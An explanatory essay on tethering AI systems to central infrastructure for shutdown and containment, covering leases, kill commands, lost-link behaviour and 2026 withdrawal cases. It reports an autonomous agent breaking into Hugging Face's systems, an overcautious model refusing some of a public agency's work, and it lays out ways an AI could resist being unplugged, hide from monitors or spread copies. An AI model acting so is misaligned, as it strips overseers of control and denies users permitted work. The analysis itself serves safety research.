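# Tethering AI systems to central infrastructure as a means of containment and shutdown

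## What a tether is and what it is supposed to guarantee

A tethered AI system is one that works only while it is in contact with infrastructure that someone else controls. The infrastructure might be a data centre, a licence server or a mobile network, and *centre* here means both the infrastructure and the people who run it. Tethering is meant to let the centre stop a model, a robot or a vehicle by withholding contact. Whether this works once other people hold the hardware depends on several assumptions.

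The word has an older use in consumer electronics. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008) called phones, games consoles and video recorders tethered because their makers could change them remotely after the sale. His main example was a patent case. In August 2006 a court in Marshall, Texas, ordered the satellite broadcaster EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of its customers' infringing boxes. Millions of these were already in people's homes, but EchoStar could comply by putting an update on its central server, which each box would collect at its next check-in. The order was on hold pending an appeal when Zittrain wrote. He was alarmed that a judge could control devices in people's homes through the manufacturer, and much the same power appeals to people who want a way to restrain AI.

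That idea became political in the summer of 2026. In June the US government made the developer Anthropic withdraw two of its models. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous agent had compromised parts of its production systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then linked the intrusion to its internal tests of its models' hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed within days.

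### Where models run

An AI model can be treated here as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Running an input through the weights to get an output is called *inference*. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do this, while others have to ask someone who has both. Who can use a model therefore depends largely on where its weights are stored and who owns the machine that holds them.

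With a *hosted* model, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over a network. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. An *on-device* model runs on the phone or robot that uses it, whether or not its weights are public. A current example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which takes in text and images and returns movements for a robot to carry out. Google DeepMind built it to run locally because many robots have to work without an internet connection, and only a select group of testers can use it. This model runs outside its maker's servers, but its weights aren't public, which makes it a much more awkward case for tethering than a chatbot.

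Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine, such as a robot. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list parcel delivery, security patrols and elder care as existing uses, and point out that these systems can do immediate physical damage in a way that purely virtual ones cannot. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, adds that control and consequences tend to fall in different places. A cloud or model provider may decide what the machine can do, while the effects on safety and jobs are felt where it works. With a tether, the people at the centre will usually not be the people standing next to the robot when it stops.

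### Two ways to stop a machine from a distance

A *kill command* is a message that tells a system to stop. It works only if it arrives and the system obeys it. A *lease* is a permission to run that expires unless the centre renews it, so the system stops if no renewal arrives. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a lease under which each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating.

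A longer lease lets a machine keep running through longer network outages, but it also delays a deliberate shutdown. Suppose a lease runs for *L* hours and the machine renews it every *r* hours, with *r* smaller than *L*. When the centre decides to refuse further renewals, the latest one is between zero and *r* hours old, so the machine keeps running for at least *L* − *r* hours and at most *L*. If the network fails instead, the machine survives any outage shorter than *L* − *r* hours. No choice of *L* and *r* can therefore protect honest users from outages of a given length without delaying a deliberate shutdown by at least as long. Nitzberg's one-minute lease would stop a chip almost at once, but it would also stop the chip whenever the link failed for much longer than a minute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that need licences to run, recommends licences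 valid for a period such as several days, so that operators have time to restore communication by another route. A chip under that scheme could keep computing for days after the centre decided to stop it.

A lease is worthless if anyone can forge one, so the machine checks that each lease has a valid digital signature. A *digital signature* is a value that a signer computes from a message and a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that a valid signature gives assurance about who signed the message and that nobody has modified it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is recent, so yesterday's permission would still pass the check today. To prevent this, the machine generates a new *nonce*, a random number used once, for each request and accepts only a signed reply that contains it.

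### Shutdown is less than containment

*Shutdown* means making a particular running system stop. *Containment* means keeping a system, its copies and its effects within set limits. Either can happen without the other, but people often use the words interchangeably when discussing kill switches, which leads to a lot of misplaced confidence.

A tether shuts down whatever is attached to it, but this achieves containment only if further conditions hold, because a system that has stopped may have left a copy on another computer or a change in someone else's database. Containment also doesn't require shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) allows an out-of-control system to survive during containment, provided that it cannot operate freely, and treats eliminating the threat as a separate, later step. If responders lift the restrictions before completing that step,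 the system can operate freely again, and a hostile one might have placed dormant copies on other devices in the meantime.

### A chatbot, a robot and a download

A chatbot on its provider's servers has about as strong a tether as a system can have. The user's phone holds only an interface, while the weights and the inference stay on the servers, so the chatbot stops working if the connection is lost. The provider also doesn't need to reach a distant machine to shut it down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* qualifies this a little, since a powerful system runs across many computers and has no single plug. Containment is harder because many hosted models now work as agents, which act through software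 tools as well as producing text, and shutting them down doesn't undo what they have already done to other people's systems. The Hugging Face intrusion arose, by OpenAI's own account, from tests that OpenAI was conducting, and the effects spread beyond its systems even though it had full power to stop the models.

A delivery robot might carry its model on board, work offline, and report to its operator once a day. If it only uploads a log and keeps delivering parcels whether or not it gets a reply, it has a connection but no tether. The operator can send a kill command at the daily report, but a robot that misses the report never receives it. (EchoStar's boxes seem to have been in this position, so Zittrain's sense of "tethered" is wider than the one used here.) If the robot instead needs a fresh permission at each report and stops when it gets none, it has a tether in the form of a lease.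 With a 36-hour lease and a daily renewal, an operator who refuses the next renewal waits between 12 and 36 hours for the robot to stop. That delay may be acceptable if the robot has a worn wheel, but it is far too long if the robot is driving at pedestrians.

A model downloaded to a private computer has no tether, because only the owner can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but that nobody can recall copies already made and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Central control can also lead legitimate users to choose a model without a tether. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The responders finished the job on GLM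 5.2, a model they ran themselves, and Hugging Face later recommended keeping a vetted self-hosted model in reserve.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for relying on a tether goes like this:

1. The system cannot act for long without the centre, and no usable copy exists elsewhere.
2. When contact or permission ends, the system stops, and stopping is safe.
3. The centre can tell which machine it is authorising, what that machine is running and where it is.
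4. The people who hold the machine cannot remove or replace the tether at a price they would pay.
5. Someone notices trouble in time, has the authority to act, and uses it properly.

Conclusion: by withholding contact or permission, the centre can reliably contain the system.

The conclusion depends on all of these. If a usable copy exists elsewhere, cutting off this one shuts it down but does not contain the system. Copies can get out through theft as well as release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise says that shutdown is relatively straightforward while AI systems run only in data centres that the authorities can find, but that once a system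 has spread, somebody first has to work out which hardware it is running on.

Premise 2 fails if the machine keeps running anyway or stops somewhere dangerous. A language model that halts mid-sentence does little harm, but a vehicle that halts on a level crossing may kill someone. Premise 3 matters because the centre has to refuse the right machine. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that anyone ordering an emergency shutdown may have to answer, including where the incident originates and who controls the means of halting it. Signatures are of limited help here, because a valid signature on a request shows only that the sender holds the right key, not where the sender is or what else it is running.

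Premise 4 mentions a price because it concerns motive as much as engineering. The record of earlier restrictions is discouraging. Zittrain judged that most software limiting what people could do with the songs and books they had bought had failed, often because skilled users cracked it early or because the market rejected it. On premise 5, Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses them money and ground to competitors. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it still unclear who would activate the switch and when doing so would be justified. The word "properly" also matters, because a centre that can halt dangerous machines can also halt inconvenient ones. The EchoStar order, for example, used a remote stop to settle a patent dispute.

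A tether with one or two weak premises still seems to do some good. Zittrain observed that most people slow down for speed bumps rather than invent ways around them, and a tether that stops careless owners and faulty robots is worth having. But adding friction is a weaker claim than reliable containment, which requires all five premises. Which premises are hardest to meet depends on the system. The provider of a hosted chatbot holds the machine, so premises 3 and 4 are almost automatically met, and the difficulty lies in 1 and 5. For a robot in a customer's yard, premises 2, 3 and 4 are all hard to meet. A downloaded model fails premise 1, so its original developer cannot claim reliable containment.

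If each of the five premises held with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all five would hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the arrangement would fail somewhat more than one time in five. Raising the combined probability to 0.95 would require a probability of about 0.99 for each premise.

The premises are probably not independent, though. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that a thief who stole the key that signs a chip's licences could generate unlimited valid ones. Premises 3 and 4 would then fail together. A system able to hide its behaviour from monitors (premise 5) is also more likely to have put a copy somewhere (premise 1). Such dependence need not lower the total. If each premise has a 0.95 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold lies between 0.75, if no two failures ever coincide, and 0.95, if they always do, so assuming independence is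 already close to the worst case. A bigger worry is that the 0.95 averages over all the ordinary days when nobody needs the tether. Every premise may be weaker on the day when a capable system or a determined owner is working against the centre. At 0.8 each, even if the premises are independent on that day, the chance that all five hold is about 0.33. These figures are round numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of any real system.

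## What stops when the centre is cut off

Premise 1 claims that the system cannot act for long without the centre and that no usable copy exists elsewhere. Whether the first claim holds depends mostly on what the centre supplies. The centre may supply the model itself, as a chatbot's provider does. It may supply only permission to run, while the machine in the field holds its own weights and does its own computing. Or it may supply neither and just send the machine useful information, such as fresh maps, traffic data and advice from a human operator.

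A user cut off from a hosted model still has the interface but gets no more answers. A machine that relies on the centre only for permission still has everything it needs to work, so it stops only if a check in its software or hardware shuts it down when its lease expires. Losing maps and human advice from the centre does not shut down a robot. It can carry on with its last map, though it will do the job worse and may get stuck at a new fence.

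Real machines can mix these arrangements. A warehouse robot might use a hosted model to interpret spoken instructions and an on-board model to walk and grip. If it loses the link, it can't take new instructions, but it can still carry a box it has already picked up.

A rough way to judge any of these cuts is by what the person holding the machine would have to replace. If they lose map data, they need another map supplier. If they lose a permission, they have to get past the check. If they lose a hosted model, they need to find another that can do the same work, which may be very hard or may take five minutes.

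### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case so far of a tether working came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for all customers that evening and left its other models running.

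The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never with an order this broad.

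Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58pm, and the next attempt, at 9:59pm, returned an error, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. One log isn't enough to establish when everyone else lost access, and most of the delay probably came from people reading and discussing the order. Still, a decision at one company ended public use of a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody had to touch a customer's machine.

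An order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service usually knows which account sent a request and roughly where it came from, but neither establishes the user's nationality. The order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Many requests also come through other companies' apps, whose users Anthropic may not know. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. A provider that runs its own servers knows which machines it is stopping, but Anthropic had no way to identify the foreign users by Friday night.

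Separating permitted users from others was easier with a short list of names. The government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to them before the general ban ended. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

This success came under nearly ideal conditions. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers had probably built much on it, and anyone who needed a model that night could use an older Claude.

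The withdrawal may also have done little to reduce the danger that prompted it. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, an attacker could have used other models throughout the nineteen days to get what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5.

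Cutting off the centre can still be useful. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. There was apparently no equivalent to switch to for work at that level, so withholding the model also withheld the ability. Premise 1 therefore has to cover slightly more than its wording suggests, because a usable substitute elsewhere defeats the purpose of a shutdown as surely as a usable copy does. Whether a substitute exists depends on the task.

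While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. When Fable 5 returned, the new classifier applied to everyone, because users of a hosted model can't keep the old version.

### A customer that wanted no tether

Seven weeks before the directive, the same company had told a federal appeals court that it could not switch off the copies of Claude that run in classified Pentagon networks. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, states that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for these copies. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model, and the company cannot see how the military uses one.

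Both accounts can be true, because different people run the machines. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the military arrangement. Anthropic provides a finished model to the department or to a defence contractor. Cloud providers and the department test the model before anyone uses it operationally, and it doesn't change after that. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The company's usage policy is a contract with no technical means of enforcement. The customer, rather than Anthropic, can turn this Claude off.

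In March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company had refused to drop two contract terms, which ruled out putting Claude in charge of lethal autonomous weapons or using it for mass surveillance of Americans. The reasons for the designation came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might try to disable the model, or alter its behaviour, during a military operation. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes his inference from that episode as "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

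Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes, though they disagreed little about the switch. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models, and that the government had backed away from its claim to the contrary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It answered the point about the missing kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in every new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made a similar point at the hearing in May. He thought it made little difference whether one considered the current model or the one the military would need three months later, as Axios'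 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

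The dependence Katsas describes is real but much weaker than a tether. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, leaving the department with an ageing one, but it could not shut that one down.

Neither side in the dispute defended the idea of a remote switch. The Pentagon treated the possibility of one as a threat, and Anthropic offered its absence as evidence that the company was safe to buy from. A military customer has reason to worry, because a supplier that can stop a model during an operation might do so by mistake or under pressure from its own staff, and an intruder who took over the supplier's systems could do it on purpose. If the model needs a live link to keep working, an enemy can also jam the link. Yet in June, about three months after the designation, another part of the same government relied on Anthropic's ability to cut off everyone else. Customers with the power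 to insist on an untethered copy may well do so, and they will tend to be the ones using AI for the most dangerous work.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. A model can do this without a message from anyone if its training leads it to refuse a task. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Trained refusals are built into the weights, so they still work without a network connection. But the centre can't trigger them when it chooses, and someone who holds the weights may be able to train them away.

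### Copies that need no centre

The Pentagon's copy of Claude is beyond its maker's control, but a known customer holds it under contract in guarded facilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, belongs to a family of models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases for download. If a government had ordered Moonshot to withdraw it, the company could have closed its own hosted service that evening, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

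A model that is easy to copy may still need expensive hardware to run. The size of a model file in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several data-centre chips. A model with four billion parameters at the same precision takes up two gigabytes and can run on a good phone. The most capable downloadable models therefore still depend on expensive hardware, even though they don't depend on their developers, which is one reason for the interest in controls on chips.

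The copies in use in late 2026 are hard to count and hard to stop, largely because a downloaded model doesn't have to report to anyone. A hosting site can count downloads, but one download may end up on a thousand machines or sit unused on one. It is easier to see why people choose such models. The Hugging Face responders who turned to GLM 5.2 had urgent, legitimate work to do, and a ban on untethered models would have taken that option away.

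Models that run on board a robot raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind released the first Gemini Robotics On-Device model in June 2025, and On-Device 2 followed in 2026. Both models can still move the robot when the network is cut. But Google DeepMind chooses who may test On-Device 2, so presumably few robots carry it. The company can turn down a tester or withhold the next version, which is roughly Anthropic's position with the Pentagon.

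A robot that runs its AI locally can still be tethered, since its maker can require it to renew a lease to keep operating. The tether would then work only if the robot's owner couldn't bypass the check.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Cutting off a hosted model is mostly enough to stop a chatbot that only produces text, but it may not be enough for an agent. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. The model requests an action, such as running a command or sending a file. The program performs it on some computer and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Cutting off the model breaks this loop, so the agent makes no new decisions, but it doesn't stop what earlier decisions set in motion.

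Suppose an agent is moving a company's data to a new supplier overnight when its provider withdraws the model. A copying program that the agent started an hour earlier keeps running, because the server's operating system runs it independently of the model. A job that the agent scheduled for 3am will still start then. Any password or access key that it created works for whoever has it until it expires or someone revokes it. If the agent uploaded a file to a public site, other people may already have downloaded it. If it handed part of the work to agents that run on another provider's models, those agents can continue following their instructions.

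The agent may not even stop. When Fable 5 disappeared, Willison received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude, as a replacement. A developer can write the program half of an agent to make this kind of switch automatically whenever its model is unavailable, and many would want to, since it keeps their product working through an outage. After a withdrawal like the one in June, such an agent would carry on with the same task, files and keys under a different model. The provider can therefore be sure only of shutting down its model, not the agents that use it.

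In the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop its models, but it could not use its own servers to determine what the agent had changed in Hugging Face's systems or to repair the damage. Hugging Face's own responders had to do both, and they could because the agent's actions had been recorded.

Records are an underrated part of containment. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, though this somewhat strained its relations with customers. The same data could help trace what an agent did in the weeks before a shutdown. Anthropic has no comparable records for Claude in the Pentagon's networks. The model there stores risk scores for prompts, but the company can't read them, so any tracing would be up to the Pentagon.

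### Six ways to be hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, grew out of a visit to the UK's Foreign Office, where officials had asked that question about dangerous AI. Technical work on off switches often concerns motives: a system with almost any goal will tend to do better at it by staying on, which gives it an incentive to resist shutdown. The essay sets motives aside and deals with mechanics, under the deliberately clumsy name *un-unpluggability*. It describes six properties that make a system hard to turn off, whatever the system is trying to do:

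- *Rapidity*: its effects outrun the people who could react.
- *Imperceptibility*: nobody notices its power, or the harm it is heading towards, until too late.
- *Robustness*: it has no single point of failure.
- *Dependence*: other things that people value would fail along with it.
- *Defence*: weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection hold off anyone who tries to disable it.
- *Expansionism*: it replicates or grows.

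These come in degrees, and enough of any one of them can be sufficient.

The essay points out that large online services are extremely robust because engineers design them to survive the loss of individual machines, and concludes that AI systems will probably become robust in the same way. Yet Fable 5, which customers could reach through Anthropic's own products and three other companies' clouds, went offline because of one company's decision. Spare servers protect a service against accidents but not against its owner, so long as every server is controlled from the same place. Downloaded copies are robust against deliberate shutdown, since a thousand copies may have a thousand owners, and someone would have to find and persuade each of them.

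Speed mattered little in June, because the government was dealing with a possible weakness and not an attack in progress. But an agent on the loose, taking one action every ten seconds, would take 1,668 actions in four hours and 38 minutes. A provider can presumably act much faster when it doesn't need a letter from Washington, but it then has to detect the trouble itself. Imperceptibility makes that difficult, especially under the Pentagon arrangement, where by design the people who know the model best cannot watch it work.

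People made the copies in all these cases, by publishing weights or installing them in a customer's network, and none of the cases shows a model copying itself. The essay allows for this, noting that humans are liable to replicate AI systems before any system does so alone. The author expected expansionism, like defence and imperceptibility, to arrive mostly with much more capable systems that understand their own situation. That may still be right, though an agent that can break into another company's production systems already has one of the abilities it would need to spread itself. The only defence in these cases was a company's legal action. Anthropic fought its exclusion from the Pentagon through two courts for more than half a year. In June, in the clearest success on record, it complied at once and limited its resistance to a public statement. That success would be much more doubtful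 if Anthropic had refused to act until a judge ruled.

The author expected dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other properties, partly because people would grow emotionally attached to AI systems. The 2026 cases provide no evidence about attachment, but they support the rest of this prediction. The Pentagon held its own copies of Claude, had full power to turn them off, and had formally declared them a risk to national security, yet it gave its offices up to 180 days to remove them. It also had another supplier, since OpenAI had agreed to provide its own technology (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). Replacing a model in working systems takes time, and Fable 5 was easy to withdraw partly because nobody had yet had time to depend on it.

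The essay's remedy is to avoid relying on unproven systems, or else to plan for losing them. For example, Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted self-hosted model in reserve. A customer with a reserve can cope with losing a hosted model, which makes it easier for a provider or a government to shut it down. But the reserve is also another copy that the centre cannot stop.

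## What a machine should do when contact is lost

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers under central control. A car or drone that carries its own model can keep moving after it loses contact, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do. Premise 2 holds that when contact or permission ends, the system stops, and that stopping is safe. Either half is easy to achieve alone. A car that cuts its motor whenever it loses signal will stop, but it could strand its passengers in a fast lane. A car that ignores the loss avoids that danger but keeps driving. Achieving both in one machine is much harder, as public incidents involving two driverless taxi fleets have shown their operators.

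### From request to expiry

A kill command can't reach a machine that is out of contact, and the machine may be out of contact for the same reason that someone wants to stop it. For example, a thief may be blocking its signal, or its software may have gone wrong. The centre can keep sending the command in case the machine comes back into range, but until it does, nobody at the centre knows whether it has stopped.

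A lease gets around this by changing what happens when no message arrives. The machine already holds an expiry time and needs nothing further from the centre to act on it. One cycle goes like this:

1. *Request.* The machine sends the centre its identity and a fresh nonce, the random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
2. *Check.* The centre looks the machine up and decides whether it may go on working. It might refuse because the owner has reported a theft, or because a regulator has ordered the fleet off the road.
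3. *Grant.* If the centre agrees, it returns a signed message containing the nonce and the length of the lease. The machine checks both the signature and the nonce.
4. *Countdown.* The machine counts down on its own clock. It should count from the moment it sent the request, since otherwise a slow reply would lengthen the lease. The clock also has to keep counting through a restart, and the owner must not be able to turn it back.
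5. *Renewal or expiry.* Some time before the end, the machine sends a new request. A new grant restarts the countdown. If none arrives before the count reaches zero, the machine stops.

A lease expires without any action from the centre, even if the centre has been destroyed. Unlike a kill command, it therefore doesn't require a message to reach the machine for shutdown to happen. It still depends on the machine obeying, because something inside the machine has to enforce the countdown.

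A sensible operator would use both stop commands and expiring leases. A command stops every machine within reach in seconds, and the rest stop when their leases expire. This makes a long lease less worrying when the problem is an ordinary fault, because most faulty machines will still receive the command. But someone who deliberately blocks the command can keep a machine running until its lease expires.

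### Thirty seconds or twenty-four hours

After the centre withdraws permission, a machine can keep running for at most one lease length. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a 30-second lease can go at most about 420 metres before it has to stop. On a 24-hour lease it can go 1,200 km, most of the way from New York to Chicago, if its battery or fuel allows.

Now suppose that the centre's servers fail for two hours while all the vehicles are working properly. On 30-second leases, the whole fleet stops within half a minute and doesn't move until the servers return. On 24-hour leases, only the vehicles whose leases expire during those two hours stop. If each vehicle renews just as its lease expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly around the clock, that is about 8% of the fleet. In a fleet of 1,000, about 83 vehicles would stop, and they would wait an hour on average.

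| Length of lease | Furthest a vehicle can go after withdrawal | Share of the fleet that a two-hour outage stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | about 420 m | all |
| 1 hour | 50 km | all |
| 4 hours | 200 km | half |
| 24 hours | 1,200 km | about 8% |

Renewing early improves the figures in the right-hand column. If vehicles on 24-hour leases renew every hour, each has at least 23 hours left when the servers fail, so a two-hour outage stops none of them and honest users are not interrupted. But early renewal also means a dangerous vehicle typically takes longer to stop. A vehicle that renews only at expiry has 12 hours left on average when the centre decides to stop it, while one that renews hourly has 23 and a half. The typical distance travelled after withdrawal therefore increases, though the maximum is still 1,200 km.

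Every setting involves this trade-off, so the operator has to weigh the likelihood and harm of a vehicle needing to stop quickly against those of a server failure. For most fleets on most days, the server failure is the greater risk. The table also omits where the vehicles stop, which matters at least as much as how many stop.

### Four machines that lose their link

A machine *fails closed* if it stops when it loses contact, and *fails open* if it carries on. A lease makes a machine fail closed after a delay. A *safe state* is the condition a machine should enter when it can no longer operate normally. Failing closed puts only some machines in a safe state, though people tend to assume it does so for all of them.

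A robot lawnmower is the easy case. It can stop its blades and stand on the grass, and the worst result is a half-cut lawn. Its designers can choose a short lease with a clear conscience. (The same goes for most uses of a chip that needs an operating licence, since an idle chip doesn't run anyone over.)

A drone can't shut down in mid-air when it loses contact, because it would fall on whatever is underneath. Makers therefore program a *lost-link* behaviour that needs no further instructions. Consumer drones commonly hover, land where they are, or climb to a set height and fly back to the take-off point by satellite navigation. Large military drones generally follow a route their operators planned beforehand, often to an area where they can try to regain contact. All of these can go wrong. A drone needs enough battery and a good position fix to return, landing on the spot is dangerous above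 a motorway, and hovering only postpones the decision until the battery runs low. To land intact, a returning drone also has to fail open for a few minutes, meaning that it keeps flying without its operator.

The safe state for a surgical robot depends on people in the operating room. If a surgeon is operating from another city and the link drops, the robot's arms shouldn't finish a cut based on the last instruction, so freezing them is a reasonable first response. But the patient may be bleeding, with instruments still inside, and needs a team at the table who can take over by hand. A lease that could expire mid-operation would be reckless. It would make more sense to check permission before the first incision and grant enough time to finish.

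When contact is lost, stopping is riskier for a car on an elevated road than for a mower, because drivers behind the car don't expect it, but less risky than for a drone, which could fall out of the sky. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines cars that a person drives over a radio link and that brake to a standstill if the connection drops. The researchers simulated about 186,000 starting scenes, based on recordings of traffic on a straight urban road, with two models of how the following driver brakes. Collision rates were high whenever the car braked immediately and substantially to a standstill. The researchers present this as evidence that such crashes are plausible, not as an estimate of how often they would happen. Drivers half expect the car ahead to slow down in fog or heavy rain, but they can't see that it has lost its connection.

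The way a machine stops matters. For example, a car at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stops in about 12 metres. A driver following 14 metres behind at the same speed, who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes equally hard, needs about 33 metres to stop but has only 26. If the car in front brakes gently instead, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes about 48 metres to stop and the driver behind has plenty of room.

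Gentle braking is also risky when nothing on board can steer, because the car travels further with nobody in control and may leave its lane or hit something ahead. Researchers in Munich have proposed that the remote driver always keep a clear path ahead that is long enough for the car to stop in. Brettin and colleagues say the length is hard to choose, because the remote driver might have to drive unreasonably slowly to keep a long path clear, while a short one leaves the car with almost no option but hard braking. A driverless taxi has more options because its own software can steer it, though it won't necessarily use them.

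### Silence has several causes

A machine that loses contact can't easily tell whether a server has failed, the machine is in a tunnel, or someone is blocking the signal, which makes it harder to choose the right response. It can recognise a deliberate refusal, because the centre can digitally sign it. If the machine is designed to keep running without contact (fail open), anyone who blocks the signal can keep it running after the centre has tried to stop it. If it is designed to shut down (fail closed), a broken antenna can stop it, and anyone who can block the signal can stop it at will.

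This choice is especially stark for anti-theft systems, because a thief has good reason to block the signal. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia became undriveable. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) described engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities. Rolf, the country's largest dealership group, said cars of every model had lost connection to their satellite-linked alarm modules. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the system had mistaken lost reception for an attempted theft. If so, it locked out the cars' owners while responding to lost contact much as its designers intended.

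Most of these owners were presumably parked when they discovered that their cars wouldn't move, which is safer than finding out on the road. Still, the incident shows that a tether can fail badly without an attacker or a decision by the centre. A designer could soften the rule by letting a car that has lost its signal finish the journey and refusing only the next start, but a thief who blocked the signal could then make one trip.

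### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On a Tuesday evening, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at 8:57pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 vehicles were affected, and local media reports that some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some riders didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, but there were rear-end collisions, and TechNode described cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

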